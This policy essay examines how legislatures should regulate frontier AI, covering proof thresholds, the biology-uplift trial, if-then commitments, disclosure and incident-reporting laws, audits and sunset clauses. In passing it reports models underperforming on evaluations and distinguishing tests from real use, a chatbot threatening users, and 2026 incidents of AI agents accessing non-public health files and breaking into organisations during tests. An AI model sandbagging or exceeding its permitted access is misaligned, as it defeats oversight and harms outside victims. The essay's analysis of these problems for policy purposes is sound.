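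Civil courts use that standard because wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying a claimant compensation. In this example the two possible mistakes are very unequal. An unnecessary rule wastes $2 billion, while failing to adopt a necessary one loses $48 billion, the $50 billion of prevented harm minus the rule's cost. Other figures give very different thresholds:

| Cost of the rule | Harm | Share prevented | Probability needed |
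|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $100 billion | 50% | 4% |
| $2 billion | $100 billion | 5% | 40% |
| $25 billion | $100 billion | 50% | 50% |
| $2 billion | $13.8 trillion | 50% | 0.03% |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | 50% | Never worthwhile |

The $13.8 trillion is an International Monetary Fund estimate of the output lost to Covid-19. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, cites it as a reference point for a catastrophic weapon. The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, which treats a risk as catastrophic above that amount of property damage. The second row matters to sceptics of regulation, who can accept an alarming estimate of the danger and still reject a rule that would do little about it.

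A 4% threshold can be used whichever side bears the burden of proof. If the evidence supported any figure from 1% to 20%, the outcome would still depend on which side bore it.

### What the formula leaves out

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so estimates of their probability, p, vary widely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts disagree even when they look at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control. Some think these risks are decades away, while others believe society-wide harm could come within months.

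Suppose one adviser puts the probability at 1% and another at 20%. A legislator who trusts them equally would use 10.5% and adopt the rule with the 4% threshold. She would reject it only if she put more than about 84% of her trust in the first adviser. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that such estimates aren't meaningful without past data to calibrate them. They have a point, since anyone can justify a rule by naming a high enough probability. But a legislature still has to decide without an estimate, and if it rejects the rule, it is acting as if the probability were below 4%.

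The formula also doesn't account for whether a loss is reversible. It treats a 10% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. Many people would pay more to avoid the second, because a country can rebuild after a moderate disaster but might never recover from a large enough one. A legislator could allow for this by giving H extra weight. But if H becomes practically unlimited, as it might for human extinction, the threshold falls to almost zero and any rule with some chance of helping seems justified. Winter and Bullock make a related objection to the precautionary principle, that it gives little guidance about what to regulate. They add that strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight, which would reduce e in the formula and could make it negative.

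The formula also compares only acting now with never acting, although the state could wait and learn more. In the earlier example, where the rule costs $2 billion and the danger has a 10% probability of being real, acting now is worth $3 billion on average. If the state instead waits for a year-long study that will establish for certain whether the danger is real, and no harm occurs during that year, it has a 10% chance of adopting the rule for a net benefit of $48 billion and a 90% chance of avoiding a needless expense. Waiting is then worth $4.8 billion on average, which is $1.8 billion more than acting now, and that difference is the value of the study's information.

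This advantage shrinks if the disaster might happen before the study ends. If a real danger had more than a 37.5% chance of causing the disaster within the year, acting immediately would be better. The calculation also assumes that the study is conclusive and that the state can't recover the cost of a mistaken rule. The case for waiting is weaker if the rule is cheap to cancel, which is one argument for giving the rule an end date.

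In practice the delay would last longer than the study. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, points out that major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term but to start building the ability to regulate now, which they expect to take years. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says it should persuade anyone who sees even a small chance that the developers' predictions of highly advanced AI will come true. The argument is strongest for spending on expertise and testing, which would still be useful if the predictions proved wrong.

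Finally, the formula counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. A rule that costs developers $2 billion and spares the residents of one city a $5 billion loss passes under the formula, and so does a rule that costs the residents $2 billion and saves developers $5 billion. Economists sometimes defend this by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers, but usually nobody requires them to. With AI, many of the losers would be people outside the AI industry, such as patients who wait longer for a new treatment or, as Bengio and colleagues mention, victims of fabricated intimate images.

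### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the state should write new rules only once it understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. A group of seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

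Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can prevent the state from ever getting it.

Their first reason is that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. And a good record can mislead people about rare failures, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

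The other reason comes from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made similar demands decades later. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article didn't list. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article.

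The history of tobacco and fossil fuels shows that people can use calls for evidence to delay justified rules. It is a weaker guide to how often such calls are wrong, because in both cases the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also include technologies that people feared but that proved harmless. A researcher's ties to industry are a reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

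The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers.

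The formula supports much of this. A process rule usually costs less, so it can be worthwhile at a lower probability of harm. It may prevent little harm directly, but it also produces information, and in the example above conclusive information was worth up to $1.8 billion. The saving depends, however, on whether the documents contain information officials can use. A form that every developer fills in with reassuring generalities would be a waste, even though it would cost less than a ban.

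Two objections remain. The first is that the measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to carry out even the most demanding ones, but those promises are little evidence of the burden on a smaller company. The second is that disclosure could lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. That is a good answer if the information is reported honestly, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects opponents to quote its test results selectively.

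After his veto, Newsom asked three prominent academics for advice, which led to the California report, with Bommasani as one of its lead writers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies, not only harms that have already happened. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

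The nuclear comparison shows that prediction can be enough evidence for the state to act, but physicists understand a bomb far better than anyone understands a frontier model. Accepting simulations as evidence doesn't settle how much weight they deserve. The report recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, as Casado does, but not that they wait to act until they understand it. Because the evidence is inconclusive, the report recommends policies that produce more evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

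Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy in their review, but they find that the quality of evidence varies greatly by risk. There is now strong empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, while claims about future capabilities depend more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. A single standard of proof for all AI risks would therefore be too low for some or impossible to meet for others.

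The positions differ less than the slogans suggest. The California report and Casper and colleagues both support rules that produce information, and both leave room for requiring more evidence before the state imposes a costly restriction. Neither settles what the state should do about a dangerous capability when the evidence arrives and is still inconclusive.

### An experiment that both sides can cite

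*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

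The main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the group with AI did so (5.2%), as did five in the group without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher rate.

The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the test they had planned.

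An opponent of restrictions can fairly say that the planned test found no benefit from AI, even with the safety classifiers off. The interval also makes a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely. Models had done well on written biology tests, but participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants also didn't face some of the obstacles a real attacker would, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

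A supporter of restrictions can fairly answer that the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded in the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of people without AI. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and models have improved since. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

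Suppose a law restricted any model that at least doubled a beginner's chance of success on such tasks. A rough calculation from the published interval gives a probability of about 13% that the models met this threshold. At a 95% standard of proof, the state couldn't show that they did, nor could the developers show that they didn't. With the same evidence, the models would stay on the market if the state carried the burden of proof and come off it if the developers did.

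The wording of the law also matters. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the models would pass a test for a doubling, which has a probability of 13%, but fail a test for any benefit, which has a probability of 85.5%. Neither result would depend on who carried the burden of proof.

The p in the formula also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed without AI, so even a precise measurement of the benefit wouldn't be enough to calculate it. Suppose the chance of an attack over some period were 1% without AI, and that the 1.42-fold benefit carried over to the whole attack. AI would then add 0.42 percentage points. For a $100 billion harm, a rule that halved this added risk would save about $0.2 billion, too little to justify a cost of $2 billion. For a harm on the scale of Covid-19, the same rule would save about $29 billion. Two people could therefore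 agree completely about the trial and still disagree about the rule because they have different attacks in mind.

### Deciding in advance what evidence will count

One way to limit such arguments is to settle them before the results come in. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer must delay the model until they are. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

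In the paper's main example, the trigger is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The paper's notes describe someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggest that a chance of success above 10% would be substantial. The developer of such a model could release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and would also have to protect the model's weights from terrorists. A developer that couldn't do both would have to keep the model off the market, and shouldn't even store it.

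This agreement can appeal to people who disagree about p. Someone who thinks the capability is imminent expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. The agreement also sets the standard of proof before anyone knows which company's product will be affected, when it is easier to be impartial.

Several developers have adopted policies of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company must "halt further development" of a model with a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Many other triggers have been vaguer. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would require a response. A company that sets no score in advance postpones the question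 of how much evidence is enough until it has a finished product to sell.

A precise trigger can still fail if the test behind it is weak. The ideal test of the weapons trigger would be to give determined beginners a model and see whether they could build and release a weapon, which is out of the question. Trials with harmless substitutes are possible but slow and expensive. Developers therefore rely mostly on quick tests, such as exam questions, that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests probably can't guide someone through the real task, but one that passes may only be good at answering exam questions.

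Quick tests are useful only while models fail them. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants received newer models while the study was still running.

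Models can also do worse on a test than they would in use. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed during evaluation, and say models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when a model seems close to the dangerous capability. This helps with small measurement errors, but not once a test is saturated, meaning every new model passes it, because the scores no longer show how close a model is.

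Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity by giving itself the burden of proof. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, and other developers took similar precautions that year. This worked for measures a company could take alone at reasonable cost. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would convince governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public but nonbinding.

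That revision suggests another weakness of voluntary triggers: the company can change them as its models get closer to meeting them. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its users. It argues that developers should pause because models have since met or nearly met these triggers. The argument is flawed because someone choosing triggers in hindsight can pick ones that have already been met. But it does show how gradually people can get used to behaviour they would once have found alarming. A trigger in a statute would be harder to abandon, though it could also tie the state to a test that had stopped working.

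Legislators could reduce that problem by attaching different measures to different levels of evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability below the threshold at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and the formula supports the same approach. If the potential harm is $100 billion, filters that cost $400 million and prevent 20% of it are worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2%. A halt in development that costs $40 billion and prevents 80% is worthwhile only when the probability is above 50%. The evidence about a model in the zone of ambiguity might easily justify the filters but not the halt.

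The law would also have to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive or every model passes it. For example, it could require the filters until the developer produced better evidence, but allow a halt only if the state produced such evidence.

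## What developers know and regulators do not

A state that has to produce evidence about a model must first obtain that evidence, most of which is held by the company that built the model. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its own engineers use it from April and releases it in July. By then the company has four months of test results, including some it would rather not publish. It knows what the model did when engineers gave it access to the company's systems, and it knows about security failures and near misses, such as an intruder it stopped just before he reached the weights. An official who first hears about the model in July can try the product and read what the company has published about it.

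Regulators can learn more about most other technologies than about frontier AI. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that they can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use publicly known science to predict how it will perform. Patents also require inventors to disclose how an invention works. Frontier developers rely on trade secrets and confidentiality agreements instead, and even companies that publish a model's weights often hide their training data and methods. University researchers can't rebuild the largest models to check a company's claims.

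Hadfield stresses that nobody, including developers, yet understands how or why these models work. A regulator with access to a company's files might learn that a model had failed a test, but neither the regulator nor the company might be able to explain why.

### Producing evidence without having to persuade

American courts distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to put evidence forward, from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the judge or jury. The two can fall on different parties. Suppose an employee claims that her company refused her a promotion because she is a woman. Once she has shown some facts that suggest discrimination, the company must produce a legitimate reason for its decision. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that the company doesn't have to prove this was its real reason. The employee still has to persuade the court, but the company must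 explain its decision because it knows why it made it.

Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. If a company deliberately destroys documents it should have kept, the court may let the jury assume they would have hurt its case.

A frontier AI law could divide the work in the same way. The state would have to persuade a judge that a model was dangerous, while the developer would have to hand over its test results and security records. This would answer much of the argument that developers should bear the whole burden because they hold the evidence, without keeping a model off the market until someone had proved it safe. The law would still have to require some testing and impose standing duties to report, since officials can't request documents they don't know exist.

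### Would developers disclose their risks voluntarily?

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to think that the state might not need to require disclosure. Suppose three developers sell models that the state can't tell apart. On average, the low-risk model causes $10 million of harm a year, the medium-risk model $50 million and the high-risk model $90 million. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. The state charges each developer a fee equal to the harm it expects from that developer's model. A developer that doesn't reveal its figure pays the average for all the developers that stay silent.

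If all three are silent, each pays $50 million. The low-risk developer therefore proves its figure to cut its fee to $10 million. The state now knows that a silent developer is medium or high risk, so it raises the fee for silence to $70 million. The medium-risk developer then reveals its figure to pay $50 million instead. Only the high-risk developer is still silent, and the state charges it the full $90 million without seeing any of its documents.

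This depends on several assumptions that fail for frontier AI. Disclosing test results can hurt a developer, because competitors can learn from them, attackers can use them to find weaknesses and opposing lawyers can quote them. Suppose disclosure costs each developer $30 million. The low-risk developer still discloses, since a total of $40 million is less than $50 million. But the medium-risk developer would have to spend $80 million to avoid a fee of $70 million, so it doesn't disclose, and the state can't tell it apart from the high-risk one.

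The state also has to know that a silent developer ran the test and is hiding the result. If disclosure is again free, but there is an even chance that any given developer never ran the test, some of the silent developers are untested, and the average harm from a silent developer's model falls from $90 million to $60 million. A developer with a bad result can then save $30 million by pretending it never ran the test.

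Outsiders need to be able to verify what a developer discloses, but they often can't repeat the tests on frontier models. A developer can also publish the five tests its model passed and leave out a sixth that nobody else knows it ran.

Even when a company's silence is obvious, it matters only if somebody reacts. Customers may not care about a danger that falls mainly on strangers, and a state can't fine a company for keeping quiet about something it had no duty to disclose. People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, participants guessed a number that another player could reveal. The other player wanted them to guess too high, and when that player stayed silent, they did so on average.

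Voluntary disclosure will therefore probably leave out many of the results that regulators most need. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each made some of it compulsory:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| When the clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Not fixed in Article 55 |
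| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes | Through a separate directive |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |

### What companies publish about themselves

All three American acts require a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, the security of its unreleased weights and the risk that a model used in-house will get around the company's oversight. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how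 much outside evaluators were involved.

Few people can check what these public documents say. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. All three acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but an attorney general has to discover that a statement is false before enforcing the ban. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

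Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they have removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But the developer decides what to remove, and the acts don't require any official to compare the redacted version with the original.

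Regulators have less information about models used only inside the company. A developer's duty to publish a report begins when it makes a model available to a third party, so it could use a model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. The acts partly close this gap by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which developers can set themselves in California but which the state agency must agree to in New York and Illinois. In all three states, the agency receives the company's summary, which may omit the information the agency would find most useful.

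### Incident reports

Incident reports should allow the state to learn what has gone wrong before journalists report it. The three American acts define a critical safety incident in almost identical terms. The definition covers death or injury caused by unauthorized access to a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

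The definition leaves out most near misses. If a criminal copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, none of the three acts would require the developer to report the theft. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a broader definition, which National Law Review lists as including theft of weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill that became the final text, replaced that definition with California's.

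Near misses are more common than disasters and can have the same causes, which is why American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting them since 1976. The argument for the narrow definition is that an agency with a small staff could miss one serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. A frontier AI law could use a system similar to aviation's, with a short form for near misses and a full report for serious harm.

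*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and any measures to correct them, "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists as serious any incident that causes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Recital 115* mentions incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so a test that goes wrong could qualify. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 for the least urgent harms.

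California, New York and Illinois all exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws, so the public sees little of them. The states' agencies will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency may have to write vaguely to stop readers from guessing which company it means.

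The state itself could also stop receiving incident reports. All three acts let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if the state designates one. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California and Illinois would not.

### Audits and independent verification organizations

An auditor can check a company's account against its internal records. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies.

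The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. An auditor could therefore read details of a failed test that the developer redacts from the attorney general's copy. The act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, but it doesn't give the state a right to obtain them.

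The audit is also limited to whether a developer has met its duties under the act, including whether it follows its own framework. It doesn't assess whether the framework is any good. A company could therefore pass with a weak framework, or fail because it missed a step in an ambitious one. An audit can still uncover important failures, such as a company skipping tests it had promised to run before a release.

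Audit mandates have been hard to enact elsewhere. CSIS reports that New York legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and that California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it before the final vote.

California has since approached the problem through SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law provides for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. CIO Dive describes a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

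Under a voluntary framework, an independent verification organization will see roughly what the developer agrees to show it. Verification could still help with one problem in the disclosure model, because it would give a low-risk developer a credible way to prove its claims. If several developers took part, customers and officials might ask why another had not. A developer with something to hide would probably not take part until staying out cost it business.

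*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests a stronger incentive. Developers would opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return nobody could sue them for damages over a customer's misuse of their models. Ball adds that a private body could pass safety information between rival developers, who might violate antitrust law if they shared it directly. But lawsuits also reveal information, because claimants can demand internal documents. A state that barred those lawsuits would need to be confident that the private body was learning at least as much.

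The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and this affects what the auditor reports, as does the auditor's access. Even an honest auditor needs somewhere to report an urgent danger, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would provide for such referrals.

### Employees who report a danger

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its documents, such as a test that managers cancelled after poor early results. She can also report to the attorney general without the company redacting her account.

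SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. Directors and officers don't receive reports in which an employee accuses them.

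The protection has gaps. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the new provisions don't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. Illinois copies most of SB 53's protections but leaves out the rule that makes the company prove it had independent reasons for dismissing someone. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

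Officials may find these reports hard to check. An anonymous employee may know only part of the story or hold a grudge, and the attorney general may have no expert who can judge a complaint about a model's training. The reports are most useful when officials can then demand specific records.

### Registration

Regulators learn from registration which companies to watch. Illinois requires a disclosure statement much like New York's, but every year instead of every two. Both states can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, and will publish a list of developers that have filed. In the EU, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or the developer learns that it will.

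The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, obtain access to a model and evaluate it. None of the three American acts gives a state agency a comparable right to test a model.

Hadfield proposes a fuller kind of registration, which she first put forward in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, which tests they had run and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. They wouldn't have to pass any test, and the information would stay confidential, much as tax records do. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so a developer that refused to register would lose sales.

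The government registry of AI models that Hadfield proposes would give officials a view of the whole industry. If one developer reported a dangerous capability, they could ask the others whether they had tested for it. But a registry containing trade secrets would attract spies. Hadfield also wants the government to be able to halt a model's use by suspending its registration, which goes well beyond collecting information. A legislature could require disclosure without granting the power to suspend, or set a separate standard of proof for suspensions.

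### How long disclosure took in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that can carry out computer tasks by itself, reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to a report that month by Anadolu Agency. Three to four months passed between the earliest test and the announcement. This delay isn't strictly comparable with the Australian one, which ended when the affected government heard rather than with a public statement. Google also had a breach during testing, so such failures aren't confined to one company's procedures.

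A 15-day reporting deadline counted from the breach itself would have informed the Australian government by 3 July, 69 days sooner. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so under its rule the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If OpenAI had discovered it on 18 June, the deadline would still have been 3 July. If it had discovered it on 26 August or later, a report on 10 September would have been on time.

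The total delay is the time a company takes to notice a breach plus the time it takes to report it, and the deadline limits only the reporting time. If a company needs 75 days to notice and nine more to report, a 72-hour deadline would reduce the total from 84 days to 78. New York and Illinois improve on California by starting the reporting period once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a breach occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But neither rule helps much if nobody has looked at the agent's logs, and starting the period at discovery even gives a company a small reason not to look.

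One answer is to require developers to look for breaches. If they had to review their agents' logs every seven days and report any breach within 15 days of finding it, regulators would learn of any breach visible in those logs within 22 days. The reviews would cost money and could expose customers' private work to more people. Short deadlines also produce incomplete first reports, although all three acts let a developer correct its report later.

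SB 53 was already in force in June, but it probably wouldn't have covered the Australian breach, however quickly OpenAI noticed it. The breach would have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes, because access to non-public files isn't a death, an injury or a catastrophe as the act defines it. Even if the breach had been reportable, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The act lets that office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation whose files a model has opened. A similar breach at a European health service might qualify as a serious incident under the EU's broader definition if it violated patients' privacy rights.

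A better rule for cases like this would cover unauthorized access to outside systems even when nobody is hurt, and would require the developer to notify the victim directly. The victim needs the information most urgently, since it can fix the vulnerability and find out what else has happened to its files.

### Why the records have to start on the first day

A legislature deciding whether to renew a frontier AI law will want to know whether the law has made a difference, which requires figures from before it could have had much effect. Suppose developers report four incidents in the law's first year and 12 in its third. The models may have become more dangerous, companies may have got better at noticing problems, or three times as many models may be in use. Legislators could tell these explanations apart only if someone had also recorded the number of models, how widely people used them and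 how long each incident took to detect, using the same definitions throughout.

Nobody can reliably reconstruct such records afterwards, because companies delete logs, employees leave and developers retire old models. Companies must also keep unredacted documents for only five years. A company that published a redacted framework in January 2026 could therefore destroy the full version in early 2031, just when a legislature might want to compare the company's early promises with what it did.

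Late start dates also reduce the evidence legislators will have when deciding whether to renew a law. If Illinois had made its law expire at the end of 2029, legislators debating renewal that year would have had at most two rounds of audits and one annual report on incidents. The first audits would have come a year after the law took effect.

The supporters of an expiring law have to win a new vote, so missing evidence would usually hurt them most. The developers they want to regulate would still have their own records and could release the parts that helped their case. Opponents also need early records to show that a law has delayed useful products or cost smaller companies more than it was worth. A legislature that wants to hear both arguments properly would have to collect figures on compliance costs and delayed releases alongside the incident reports, starting the day the law takes effect.

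## How a sunset clause works

Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist, proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. Statutes would have a limited term, and an agency whose statute was about to expire would have to revise it based on ten years' use. In the 1970s the campaign group Common Cause took up the idea and renamed it "sunset". Lowi later complained in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset* that the idea lost its substance as it became popular. The reformers wanted shorter-lived programmes and more efficient government, while he wanted Congress to stop writing vague laws that left the real decisions to bargaining among well-organised interests.

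A sunset clause with only an automatic end date may satisfy someone who mainly wants fewer rules, but someone who wants better rules also needs the clause to require a serious review before that date.

### What the clause has to settle

A frontier AI law could say "This act expires on 1 January 2030", but its drafters would first have to decide whether to put an end date on the whole law, on one duty or on the agency that enforces it. Senator Edmund Muskie wanted sunsets to apply very broadly. His 1977 bill would have made Congress review and reauthorise government programmes at least every five years (Congressional Record, *Sunset Act of 1977*), and his later version every ten (Congressional Record, *Sunset Act of 1979*). Congress enacted neither. Kysar (2011) recounts in *Lasting Legislation* that some senators attacked the 1977 bill because lobbyists had got tax breaks removed from the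 review.

A sunset clause that covers only part of a law can separate provisions that depend on each other. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, objects that nothing in the bill tied its preemption of state laws to the federal duties that would replace them. If a court struck down the duties, the preemption would remain. The preemption could also outlast the duties if only the duties had an end date.

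A sunset clause can end a law on a set date or with an event. Some American pandemic laws ended "on September 30, 2020", and others ended with the national emergency (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). If the law ends with an event, legislators don't have to guess how long a problem will last, but somebody has to decide when it is over. An American bankruptcy law of 1800 ran for five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, which gave legislators a full session in which to renew it (Gersen, *Temporary Legislation*, 2007).

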